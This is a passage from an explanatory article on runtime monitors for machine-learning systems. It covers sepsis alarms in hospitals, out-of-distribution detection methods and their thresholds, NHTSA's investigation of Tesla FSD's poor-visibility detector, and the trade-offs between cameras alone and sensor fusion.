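A regulator's approval still gives little information about how a model will perform in a particular hospital. Finlayson and colleagues recommend running a model silently before staff see its output, as Dutta and colleagues did, and the 2026 study of four health systems also calls for local validation. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, asked them in voluntary guidance to check and monitor their AI tools.

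This is hardest for the hospitals with the fewest resources. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months by the Sepsis-3 definition. If a model caught 60 percent of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent. By the SEP-1 definition they had only 19 cases, and the range would be from below 40 to above 80 percent.

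Once the alarm is live, it also changes the data used to judge whether it works. A doctor who responds to a false alarm may order a culture and antibiotics, and because these orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, the alarm may then be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues considered this possibility in 2026 but found no rise in sepsis rates after the second version went live. A useful alarm can also be counted as false, because a patient whose early treatment prevents organ failure never meets the definition. To find out which effect is larger, a hospital would have to withhold the alarms from randomly chosen patients or wards and compare the results.

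## Tesla's detector for poor visibility

Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alarm in April 2020 after nurses complained. When a car drives into fog, there is no time for people to report a problem, so a runtime monitor has to detect that conditions are outside the operational design domain and hand control to a person. Tesla's cars have such a monitor for poor visibility, and NHTSA is investigating whether it works.

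### How a monitor recognises an unfamiliar input

The simplest monitor works like Varshney's reject option and raises an alarm when the network's confidence falls below a threshold. This method works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the answers given with 90 percent confidence are right. According to the National Academies committee, calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. A network calibrated on clear days may therefore be badly calibrated in fog.

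Another method compares several networks that developers trained separately. Confidence can be low because the image itself is ambiguous or because the training data contained too few images like it, and the committee recommends groups of models for estimating the second kind of uncertainty. If network *k* of *K* gives the possible answers the probabilities $p_k$, and $\bar p$ is their average, a standard measure of disagreement is

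$$D=H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

*H* is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose five networks classify a distant grey shape as either "car" or "no car", and each gives "car" 60 percent. Then *D* is zero, because all five give the same probabilities, even though each is uncertain. If three of them instead give "car" 99 percent and the other two give it 1 percent, the average is still about 60 percent. But *D* is now 0.89 bits out of a possible 1, evidently because the training data did not determine how to classify such a shape.

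A monitor can also measure how far an input lies from the training data. The inner layers of a network turn an image *x* into a list of numbers *z*(*x*), its internal representation. The monitor finds the training image with the most similar representation and raises an alarm if the distance to it is too large:

$$d(x)=\min_i\|z(x)-z(x_i)\|$$

Engineers can train a detector for conditions they can name in advance. The National Academies committee describes one for a car that may drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. It takes the car's position from GPS and uses cameras to measure the light and check for fog or rain. Engineers have to train it on examples that "surround" the permitted domain, covering every way the car could leave it. The camera part of such a detector is also learned and makes mistakes.

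### Choosing the threshold

All these methods produce a score, and engineers have to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Suppose a car drives for 10,000 minutes, 100 of them in degraded visibility. A monitor that catches 95 percent of the degraded minutes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clear ones misses 5 degraded minutes and raises 99 false alarms. Of its 194 alarms, 95, or 49 percent, are correct.

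The table shows the effect of moving the threshold. It assumes that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for clear minutes and one for degraded minutes, spaced to produce the middle row.

| Threshold | Degraded minutes missed, of 100 | False alarms in 9,900 clear minutes | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 495 | 17% |
| Middle | 5 | 99 | 49% |
| High | 19 | 10 | 89% |

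A developer whose customers complain about needless alerts or braking has a strong incentive to choose the high threshold. Compared with the middle threshold, the high one removes nine in ten false alarms but nearly quadruples the misses. Reducing both at once requires a more accurate score, which could come from more varied training data or another sensor.

Counting minutes does not measure whether alerts come early enough. In the table, an alert one second before a crash could still count as a catch. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (67 mph) and the driver needs three seconds to take over. The car covers 90 metres before the driver brakes and, with hard braking at 7 m/s², another 64 metres before it stops. If fog limits the view to 100 metres, an alert that comes when a stationary car first becomes visible is 54 metres too late. The monitor therefore has to respond to the fog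 before an obstacle comes into view.

The risk also depends on which minutes the monitor misses. Suppose the driving software would fail to detect a vehicle ahead in 10 of the 100 degraded minutes. If the monitor's misses are independent of these failures, it will miss 5 percent of those ten minutes, or half a minute on average. If all five of its misses fall among the ten, the driver will get no warning in five of them, ten times the average for independent misses.

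### Why the monitor and the network can fail together

The National Academies committee gives a reason to expect such an overlap. It calls deep networks "lazy", because they learn to represent only those aspects of an image that the training task requires. If something new differs from the training data in a way that never varied there, its representation may look familiar. A single unit with two inputs shows how this can happen:

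$$z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_2$$

Let $x_1$ measure the strength of the edges in part of an image and $x_2$ the amount of haze. If every training image is clear, $x_2$ is always zero, and so is the gradient for $w_2$. The training data therefore never changes this weight, and weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls it towards zero. Haze then has no effect on *z*. If fog hides the edges of a car, *z* is the same as for an empty road on a clear day. Its distance to the training data is zero, so a monitor based on *z* raises no alarm. Other networks trained on the same clear images would also be insensitive to haze, so comparing their outputs might not help either.

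Real fog changes contrast, colour and texture together, and most training sets contain some variation in all of these, so a distance-based monitor may well react to it. Nobody can guarantee this, but engineers can estimate how well the monitor detects novel conditions by leaving some, such as dust, out of the training data and measuring how often it flags them. They can then add more kinds of conditions to the training data and see how quickly the monitor improves on those still left out. The estimate still assumes that future novel conditions will resemble the ones left out.

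Fog, glare and dust are an easier problem than truly new conditions because every carmaker knows about them and can film them. A detector trained on such footage can avoid the driving network's gaps if it does not simply reuse that network's representation.

### Nine crashes

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it at all times. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It developed a "degradation detection system" for this change and installed it in new and existing cars through a software update.

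On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian in poor visibility. Tesla filed its crash report with NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detector the next day. On 17 October, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million vehicles. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

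On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had counted nine incidents, with one person killed and one injured, and it was examining six more. In 2024 the agency had asked whether FSD's controls reacted appropriately to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new analysis, focuses more narrowly on whether the detector, a runtime monitor, recognises a degraded state and warns the driver in time.

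In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software and the detector therefore failed together. However, crashes are a biased sample, because a timely warning usually prevents one, so they cannot show how often such joint failures happen.

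Tesla found in its analysis that the updated detector "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if it had been installed. All nine come from cases that the old detector handled badly, so this result does not mean that the new one catches only a third of degraded conditions. In the worked example, catching a third of the 5 missed minutes would raise the catch rate from 95 to about 97 percent. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls the result a failing grade, which is too harsh if it refers to all degraded conditions. But Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented any of the nine crashes. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

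The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The public record also does not include the number of miles driven with FSD in fog, glare or dust, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate from the count.

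### Handing over to the driver

A warning helps only if the driver is ready to take over. In its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA suspected that drivers in the first four crashes might not have known that they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. With FSD, the driver has to decide whether the fog is too thick, and the detector is supposed to inform that decision.

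Drivers may also be unfit to decide. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, warned Tesla in an email that a feature apparently aimed at drowsy drivers could encourage them to rely on FSD when they could not supervise it. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators they had been asleep with FSD engaged, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part.

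### What NHTSA asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 further questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) names two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, the agency asks how large the training, validation and test sets are, how many examples show fog, glare or dust, and where Tesla set the threshold. It also asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct non-alarms, the four counts used in the worked example.

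These questions suggest that both components are trained classifiers, but the public record does not show how Tesla's detector is built. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the company's explanations of FSD in reduced visibility secret "in perpetuity", because competitors could use them to improve their technology. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later reply was entirely confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the detector uses confidence, disagreement, distance or a separate network, or whether it shares parts with the driving software.

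NHTSA asked which updates since April 2023 were meant to reduce needless braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether they also made the system miss more real cases. It also asked why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. These changes make false alarms less annoying, but they also make drivers more likely to overlook correct alerts.

The agency asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver and disengage. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise. Tesla can list those it has tested, but the National Academies committee's reasoning implies that no developer could complete that list.

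The letter also quotes public statements, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they are accurate. If that statement described the operational design domain, no fog would be outside it, and the detector would never need to hand over control.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA gave it until 23 September for eight of them, including the one on needless braking (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December 2026, no recall, defect finding or closure of the case had become public. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. The analysis is not a finding that the cars are defective, and the agency's letters refer to an "alleged defect".

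### Cameras alone or different kinds of sensor

Jalopnik quotes two reasons Musk gave for dropping radar. He said that Tesla's cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, and that cameras and neural networks should be enough because people drive with eyes and a brain. The second argument has some merit in clear weather, but in dense fog human eyes fail too, and a careful driver slows down or stops. A camera system that drives like a person would have to detect poor visibility as reliably as that driver does.

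The argument about noise is better than its critics allow. Suppose a car combines two independent, unbiased estimates of the distance to the vehicle ahead, giving the camera a weight of *w* and the radar 1 − *w*. With typical errors of $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$, the combined error σ and the best weight are given by

$$\sigma^2=w^2\sigma_c^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_r^2,\qquad w^*=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_r^2}$$

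An example that favours Musk's case has a camera error of 1 metre and a radar error of 3 metres. Weighting the two equally gives an error of 1.58 metres, so adding radar makes the estimate worse. With the best weight, 0.9 for the camera, the error is 0.95 metres, slightly better than the camera alone. Radar therefore makes the estimate worse only if the software combines the two badly, which can easily happen in practice because the errors change from scene to scene.

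If fog raises the camera's error to 10 metres, the combined error is 2.9 metres with the right weights. If the software keeps its clear-weather weights, the combined error is 9 metres, and the radar hardly helps. Even with a second sensor, the software therefore needs a monitor to determine which sensor is reliable. But the second sensor makes monitoring easier. If the radar detects a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the disagreement is a warning, whether or not the camera's network ever learned to represent fog.

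This benefit depends on the sensors failing in different conditions. A second camera behind the same windscreen would add very little, since low sun can dazzle both. Jalopnik claims that fog, glare and dust have little effect on either radar or lidar. That is broadly true of radar, but lidar measures distance with laser light, which thick fog and dust scatter. Radar gives only coarse detail and picks up false echoes from bridges and signs, and some of those echoes could cause the needless braking that Tesla has tried to reduce.

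Tesla has also tried to improve the cameras. In April 2025 it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminated degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that have it. Even if the claim is correct, it covers only glare, whereas fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the camera.

The trade site Electrek reports that Tesla removed radar against the advice of its own engineers, who had warned that the environment could interfere with cameras. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has asked for every message, test and report connected with it. The document is not public, and its title does not establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. In a crash where FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, a radar that did detect it could have triggered the brakes without waiting for the driver.
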